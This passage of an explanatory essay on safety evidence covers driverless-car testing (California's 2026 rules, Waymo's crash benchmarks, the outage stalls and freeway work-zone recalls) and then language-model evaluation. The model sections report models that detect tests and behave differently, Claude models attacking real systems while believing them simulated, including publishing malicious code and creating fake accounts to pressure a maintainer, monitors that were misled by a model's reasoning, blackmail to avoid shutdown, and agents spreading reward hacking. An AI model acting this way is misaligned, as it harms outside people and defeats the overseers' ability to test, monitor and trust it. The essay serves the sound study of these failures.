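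Driverless test mileage in California fell after the suspension. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) gives a total of 3,267,792 driverless miles for the year to November 2023, and its *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 552,895 for the year after. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Cars Covered 5x More Test Miles in California in 2023* (2024) reports that Cruise drove 63 per cent of the first total, so Cruise's absence accounts for about three quarters of the fall.

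### The rules of April 2026

California ended disengagement reports when it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies now report three other kinds of event:

- **System failures.** A malfunction stops the automation from reliably doing its share of the driving, and a test driver takes over.
- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely.
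- **Hard braking.** During testing on a road with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour, a car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, and loses at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour.

The braking rule leaves companies much less to interpret, because a sensor can measure everything it covers. It also addresses a known problem, since sudden braking can cause rear-end collisions. A study cited by the State Assembly found that these made up 58 per cent of the driverless-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. Companies must report immobilisations in commercial service as well as in testing, together with the miles they drive.

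Under the new rules, companies must also progress in phases, from testing with a driver to testing without one and then to commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum as 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

After 50,000 miles without a given kind of event, the zero-failure bound on its rate is about one in 16,700 miles. Human drivers on city streets have a police-reported crash about once every 246,000 miles, according to figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The bound is therefore almost 15 times the human crash rate. A car that crashed five times as often as people do would still have about a 36 per cent chance of driving 50,000 miles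 without a crash.

California's minimum test mileage will stop a system that fails every few thousand miles, but it cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver. The state also requires each company to submit a safety case for its hardware, software and operations, and most of the reason to trust a car will have to come from that safety case.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has much better evidence of real-world outcomes than a disengagement count, because it compares its driverless cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than expected from its human benchmark, and 82 per cent fewer causing any injury.

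The first percentage is based on few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, or about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. If we treat the benchmark as exact and allow for chance variation in the count of 3, the true reduction could be as low as 85 per cent, which would still be large.

To build the benchmark, Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human fleet. Counting that collision once would make people look safer than they are, since a collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car counts in full against Waymo.

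Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate for location. Its taxis spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often per mile, so it gives those districts more weight. The makers of the stop-sign camera could use the same method to correct for glare. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the public mileage data has only annual averages.

For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the human rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, using a federal estimate that 32 per cent go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 per cent to about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes.

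The benchmark leaves out freeways. Waymo says it does not yet have enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The cities also get little or no snow, so neither side of the comparison covers driving in it. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths either, because it judges its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

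Waymo's 271 million miles also come from many versions of its software. Waymo defends combining them by saying that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and that recent miles make up most of the total. An earlier edition of its page listed 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, so the fleet drove 37 per cent of the total in the first half of 2026.

A pooled record averages over past versions, though, so it may not reflect how safe the current one is. If a release made serious crashes ten times as common, it would still have about a one in three chance of causing none in its first 10 million miles, which the fleet can cover in about 18 days. Waymo would notice sooner if minor injuries also rose tenfold, because the fleet would have about 70 injury crashes in that distance instead of about seven. But a fault that appears only in rare and severe situations would not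 cause that increase.

Waymo uses a separate set of tests and a safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough, and treats the crash record as a later check on them. It argues that a good record builds confidence in this process, and therefore in how releases will perform in new areas. This is a reasonable way to apply evidence from old versions to new ones, but it depends on the process accounting for what is different about the new area.

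### An outside study and the Austin result

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers in a different way. Until June 2025, companies had to tell the federal government about even trivial contacts that most people would never report to the police. The researchers took the reports from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and used the descriptions to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. After further exclusions they had 736 crashes, and they judged that 159 of them would or might have been reported.

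Sixty-four of those 159 crashes involved Waymo cars driving without a human, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent. The judgements were subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each one, and they counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

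The results vary between cities, and between the two comparisons:

| City | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| **All areas** | **82% fewer** | **68% fewer** |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin, 4 per cent above the human rate, rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one crash fewer, it would have been 48 per cent below the human rate. Two crashes in that distance are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the Austin sample was relatively small. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its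 own comparison was clearly favourable. But in 2024 there was almost no local evidence on whether success in Phoenix would carry over to Austin.

In San Francisco, much of the gap probably comes from what each comparison measures. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller reduction there may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. The human benchmarks also differ. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, after adjusting for dense streets and unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27, using police reports from a wider urban area that includes Oakland. Even against this lower benchmark, Waymo had about 76 per cent fewer injury crashes, so its advantage does not depend on the company's choice of method.

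The reduction in injuries is partly because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues treat this as a statistical bias, but also as a possible benefit to the public unless robotaxis add to traffic.

Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from their study because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them. Freeways were outside the cars' *operational design domain*, the roads, weather, speeds or other conditions in which a company declares its system fit to operate. About 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to new locations or to other companies. They found 41 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars, but could not calculate a comparable rate because Cruise had not published the mileage they needed.

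### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Many cars nevertheless stalled. At a dark signal, a car sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. The State Assembly counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

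A calculation shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. A small power cut might raise that to 18, and the staff would still keep up. If a large one raises it to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will take half an hour to reach someone. The company can infer very little about how the system will perform at 30 requests a minute from good performance at 18.

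Testing one car at a dark traffic signal, however often, would not reveal this problem. The car can respond correctly every time, including by asking for help when unsure. The tests had not covered many cars asking for help at once. The tests of individual cars were also less independent than they looked, because all the cars relied on the same staff.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, described the road conditions as unusual but foreseeable. He had already called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote staff and lost communications. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff helped them could matter. A company that treats each car as a separate system would have no reason to plan for that.

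Waymo paused its service in the area during the outage. It later began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks, and the company needs evidence that the cars can do without them.

An event like this would hardly show up in the cars' crash record, because a stationary taxi can delay a fire engine without touching anything. California's new reports on immobilised cars should include some of these stops. But their definition covers cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away, so a car that waits ten minutes for an answer and then continues by itself may not count.

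### Freeway work zones

Waymo had driven on California highways for years before it offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Within a year, it had stopped the rides twice because cars drove into areas closed for construction.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned work zones |
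| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway service with new software |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
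| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, gives two causes for the spring incidents: some cars failed to recognise the work zone, and others gave too much priority to avoiding a different hazard on the freeway. A car might therefore handle a row of cones and a nearby hazard correctly in separate tests but choose wrongly when it meets both at once.

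The June software recognised work zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to make cars less likely to enter planned work zones and to let remote staff help more if one did. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

The incidents continued, and the later recall documents list eight in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the earlier restrictions and corrections (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

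Under its 2018 rules, the DMV could respond to a problem only by suspending or revoking a whole permit. The April 2026 rules allow it to restrict on which roads, at what speeds or in what weather a company's cars can drive, so the DMV could close the freeways to Waymo and leave its city service running. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

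Both November recalls cover 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on a permanent fix. The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the software update for that recall on 6 November.

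Waymo's cars have also had trouble in other unusual conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a May 2026 recall of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a December 2025 recall of cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the school bus fix had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

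### A fault that has caused no crash

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents of October and November. The number of crashes a fault causes is, on average:

crashes = miles driven × incursions per mile × chance that an incursion ends in a crash

A crash count measures only the product of how often cars make an error and the chance that the error causes a crash. If cars often enter closed lanes but the lanes happen to be empty, the count stays at zero. It would also be zero if the cars never entered closed lanes, so you can't tell from the count whether a fleet has this fault.

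The eleven incidents in the autumn ended without harm, but this is weak evidence that the incursions are harmless. By the calculation behind the zero-failure bound, eleven harmless outcomes in a row are compatible with a collision in up to 24 per cent of such incidents. Even this figure assumes that the incidents are independent, and cars that enter the same closure on the same night are not.

Waymo's published comparison also leaves out freeways, so it could not have revealed the problem. Even if it had included them and a car had seriously injured a road worker, Waymo's total would have risen from about 3 serious crashes to 4, against roughly 58 expected, and the reported reduction would have fallen only from 95 per cent to 93.

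People found the fault by looking at events that come before crashes. Waymo's safety committee reviewed the April incidents within days, and the DMV acted on repeated incursions without waiting for an injury. Such events are still effects evidence, since someone has to watch the cars in use to observe them. They accumulate faster than crashes and indicate which condition is causing trouble, but only if engineers or regulators have decided to look for them.

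### Waymo's reply

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The company stressed that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and said it was working with the state to resume freeway service. In earlier disputes, it pointed to its overall safety record.

That record is strong, and it has held up as the service has grown. Teoh and colleagues found 68 per cent fewer crashes, and earlier studies of the same programme found reductions of 64 and 55 per cent. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that, when Waymo had driven about 170 million miles, it claimed 13 times fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That is a reduction of about 92 per cent, compared with 95 per cent at 271 million miles. A passenger crossing Phoenix has good reason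 to prefer a Waymo to an average human driver.

The freeway incidents are harder to accept as isolated. There were thirteen in the spring and eleven in the autumn, in two states, and the second group came after a repair meant to prevent them. TNW points out that work zones are an everyday feature of American freeways. Struggling with them is therefore a more serious problem for a driverless car than struggling with something like a citywide power cut.

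It is less clear whether the ban makes people safer. Some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now travel with human drivers, who also crash and sometimes stray into closed lanes. Comparing the two would require knowing how many work zones Waymo's cars drove through correctly and how often human drivers make the same mistake. The crash comparison for city streets doesn't include either number.

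Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants Waymo to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Those tests can provide evidence about construction zones if the cars encounter enough of them and someone records how the cars respond, including when there is no crash.

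## Language models: when the test differs from real use

Some systems, unlike the Mark 14 torpedo, can detect that they are being tested, and they may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. For these systems, being tested is itself a condition, present in every test and absent from almost all use.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. In these tests a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while its driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The steering wheel hardly moves, which is unusual on a real journey. The software used clues like this to recognise a test and switch the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said about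 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Repeating the laboratory tests would only have produced more passes. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. In the stop-sign example, the tests included no smoke, which was present in 2 per cent of use, so the failure rate was uncertain by two percentage points. The Volkswagen tests left out ordinary driving, which was nearly all of the cars' use, so the laboratory results left emissions on the road almost entirely uncertain.

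Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to run their full emissions controls only when the software detected a test. A language model could learn a similar rule without anyone intending it, because training does not determine which of many rules a network will use. If every training example looks like a test, "behave well" and "behave well only when this looks like a test" fit the examples equally well.

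### How well models can recognise a test

In 2025 Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and more recent tests, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. After reading each transcript, a model answered up to five questions about where the transcript came from. The model's score for that transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test.

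Both teams report AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen test transcript than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model in the 2025 study reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. In the 2026 study, the models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did best in its family. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87, though Anthropic's first model was also smaller. All three companies have since released newer models, which can probably do better.

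Some of the models' apparent skill at telling tests from real use may be an artefact. Li and colleagues found that which model had written the replies accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real conversations. Every model that judged the conversations rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

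If a model's scores separate tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89, and the scores for each follow bell curves of equal width, there is a cut-off that correctly labels about 81 per cent of tests and wrongly labels about 19 per cent of real conversations as tests. Suppose the model misbehaves only when it has not labelled a situation as a test. It could then misbehave in 19 per cent of tests and 81 per cent of real conversations, which is about four times as often in use. A thousand tests without a failure would normally support an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate in use, but here they support a limit of only about 1.3 per cent. If the model labelled 99 per cent of both kinds correctly, the limit would rise to about 30 per cent.

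### Recognising a test and acting on it

That calculation assumes the worst about how the model uses the label. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could tell the difference when asked, and they treat the result as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

Models sometimes write that they are being tested without being asked. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's test results at release, records a rise in this rate from 20 to 80 per cent during training. These figures may be too low, since a model can process the signs of a test without writing about them.

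A model that recognises a test might behave better because it is being examined, or worse because nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. Recognising the test might also make no difference, as with a driver who would stop at a red light whether or not an examiner was in the car. An evaluator who sees a model behave well and often mention being tested can't easily tell which of these is happening. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give Anthropic an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend. The model had so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator did not trust the results.

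### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

In 2026 several models made the opposite mistake. In a common kind of cybersecurity test, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during such tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

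Anthropic was most concerned about the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model put a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes the machines all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter a company's live database.

Throughout the run, the model's written reasoning generally described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79 per cent of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified about 1 per cent as real, described 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest. So the model could read the evidence correctly in a short exercise but did not do so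 in the middle of a long task.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with different evidence. In some replays, it added signs of a real system just before the model would commit to the upload. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it carried on stayed at about 45 per cent. An unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22 per cent of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

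In another incident, an unreleased research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Someone who read only the original record might have taken the stop as evidence that the model's training had worked.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Training may have made the problem worse. Many training exercises are simulations, so Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to treat unclear situations as simulations too.

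The model's reasoning could also mislead a monitor. A monitoring program that Anthropic tried out flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it read both the reasoning and the actions. It flagged about half when it read only the actions.

Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough possible signs of internet access to need a closer look, so dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate.

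### Telling the model that the target was real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026, after deliberately giving the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

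Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed this run for AISI in a simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model continued from, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

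Anthropic's unambiguous statement worked better than AISI's 16 facts, perhaps partly because of its position. Anthropic put the statement in the last output the model read before acting, while AISI put the facts in a summary of past work. In a separate Anthropic experiment, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90 per cent of replays when it came last, but in 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. A test that gives a model its rules and immediately checks whether it follows them could therefore overstate how well it will follow them hours into a task.

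AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. For the other runs, it gives the main kind of reason found in the model's written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
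| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it could not see how to carry out an attack, so it might attack if doing so became easier. Opus 5.5's score is more reassuring because it mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task.

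The improvement is reassuring, but Opus 5.5 and the other newer Claude models often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. Mythos 5 also wrote that its surroundings were simulated, but it was attacking a real person.

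Results also depend heavily on the details of the scenario. Anthropic built a simulated copy of its own Mythos 5 incident, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in it roughly 30 per cent of the time. In AISI's scenarios, the same two models tried to deliver malicious code in 1 per cent of runs or fewer. The two tests did not count exactly the same actions, but either result alone would have been a poor guide to the other.

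### Training on cases like the test

Developers often respond to a bad test result by training the model on similar cases. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to train older Claude models not to behave this way.

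Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on dilemmas like those in the test. This improved its test score, but not its results on separate audits of its behaviour in other situations. They also trained a model to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own. These examples were much less like the test, yet misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. The researchers think this training helped because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers.

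Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. It was trained on artificial dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence about the cause.

All of this evidence comes from one company's models, and the audits are also tests, so they don't measure real use. They do show that the improvement failed to carry over to a second set of tests, which is a reason to doubt that it would carry over to real use. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, later put frontier models in new scenarios and found four other kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, which nobody could have inferred from a low blackmail rate.

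### Agents alone and in teams

Companies increasingly run AI agents in groups, but many tests examine one agent at a time. Such tests can miss problems that arise only when many systems operate together. When Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco, each car could cope with a dark traffic light, but the fleet together overwhelmed the remote staff.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests for checking the code was faulty. An agent could stay honest by reporting the fault, or by submitting correct code and accepting a failed test. It cheated if it broke its instructions by writing code to satisfy the faulty test. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated.

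Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous code and whether it had been accepted. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If these agents' usual rate was the 7 per cent found in the first experiment, the rate in this condition was about 13 times what a test of single agents would have shown.

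Imitation explained only part of the difference between single agents and teams. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When he gave the same sentence to single agents with an empty file, 30 out of 68 (44 per cent) cheated, about six times the rate without it. A customer might make the same change without considering its effect.

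The task was artificial, though, because every problem contained a faulty test and the agents could see which code had been accepted. Most real programming work offers fewer opportunities for this kind of cheating, so the 94 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary teams. It does give developers a reason to test agents in the same groups and with the same instructions as in real use.

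### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's behaviour depends on recognising a test, researchers can try to find that recognition inside the network and change it. Heidari and colleagues did this with models whose weights are public. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. As a network processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. The researchers calculated:

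direction = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator")

They then scored any new prompt by how far its activations point in this direction. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for real users and (1, 1) for evaluators. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number matters. A new prompt with activations (2.8, 4) looks like real use, because its first number, 2.8, is closer to 3 than to 1.

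In all six models that Heidari and colleagues examined, the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But the score correlated only weakly with written remarks about being tested (rank correlation below 0.19), and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no such remark.

Researchers can also use *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction in the activations while the model runs, so that it processes a test more as it would process real use, or the reverse. When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the "evaluator" side, the models wrote more about being tested. The study did not measure whether the models also behaved better or worse.

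Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) describe experiments in which altering a model's internal representations of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. Suppressing these representations made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often in some tests. Its good behaviour in those tests had therefore depended partly on recognising that it was being tested, which the ordinary scores could not have shown.

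If steering leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, the evidence is weaker, because the network may represent the same distinction in a second form that the researchers did not find. Steering can also damage the model in ways that prevent misbehaviour. At some strengths, for example, one of Heidari and colleagues' models returned empty answers. Researchers still have to check the steered model's behaviour by running it on a set of scenarios, so the result holds only for situations like those.

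Other tools look for signs of a particular thought without changing anything. For the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic used one that turns activations into a description in ordinary language. In 234 steps the model's reasoning referred to the environment as simulated, and in 44 of these the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. This might mean the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool's descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic calls the evidence inconclusive.

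The other 190 steps may also have contained such doubts. A test oracle that misses half of all failures doubles the upper limit on the failure rate. But nobody yet knows what share of hidden doubts or intentions these tools miss, so a search that finds none can't set a limit on how often they occur.

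## Evidence from design: analysis, proof and enforced limits

Besides looking inside a trained model, engineers can analyse a program's code, prove a theorem about a small network, or build a system so that one part limits what another can do. Such evidence from design can support claims about untested conditions, as long as the engineers have described those conditions correctly.

### From rats to people

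If we know how something works, we know which features of a situation matter and how the outcome changes with them. For example, a lorry's weight affects a bridge but its colour doesn't. But an engineer who calculates the effect of a heavier lorry also has to know that the bridge will carry the new load in the same way as the old one.

The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this difficulty in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about scientists who study one population to learn about another. For example, they may give a chemical to rats to find out whether it causes cancer in people. The result applies to people if the chemical acts the same way in both species. But to establish that, the scientists seem to need to know how it acts in people, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*.

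In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott explains Steel's answer with the example of aflatoxins, poisons produced by some moulds. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer than others, but Khosrowi (2019) points out in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that many of them also had hepatitis B, itself a major cause of liver cancer. Researchers could not ethically settle the question by feeding aflatoxins to people.

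Researchers instead compared how mice, rats and people process the poison. The first stage of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second stage, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and people did not. The poison also caused the same kind of DNA mutation in living rats as in human cells in a dish. Rats were therefore a better guide to people than mice were for this question.

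Steel concludes that scientists need to know only part of the causal chain in the new setting. They should compare the two populations at the stages most likely to differ, especially late stages that any effect must pass through. If an earlier difference would have to show up at a late stage, a match there is evidence that the earlier stages match too.

Khosrowi thinks this method is better at explaining effects that have already appeared than at predicting new ones. Researchers could look for the effects of aflatoxins because people had already eaten them. Before a government introduces a new policy, its late stages have not happened, and the statistical data that economists prefer can't show whether they will match those in the trial. Reweighting the trial's results doesn't solve this. Extra lessons might help pupils in one school system but harm them in another, where classmates look down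 on those who attend. An analyst who adjusted only for the number of pupils taking extra lessons would move the prediction in the wrong direction.

Software engineers have one advantage over biologists and economists because they can read the program, and the same program runs in the new conditions as in the old. They still have to work out what inputs the new conditions will produce.

### The Patriot's clock

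On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery was protecting the area but did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

After detecting a missile, the Patriot's radar predicted where it would appear next and ignored everything outside the range gate, a small area around that point. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has infinitely many digits in binary, as one third does in decimal, so the computer had to cut it short. According to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, the stored value was too small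 by about 0.000000095.

In 100 hours the clock counted 100 × 60 × 60 × 10, or 3.6 million, tenths of a second. The error had therefore grown to:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

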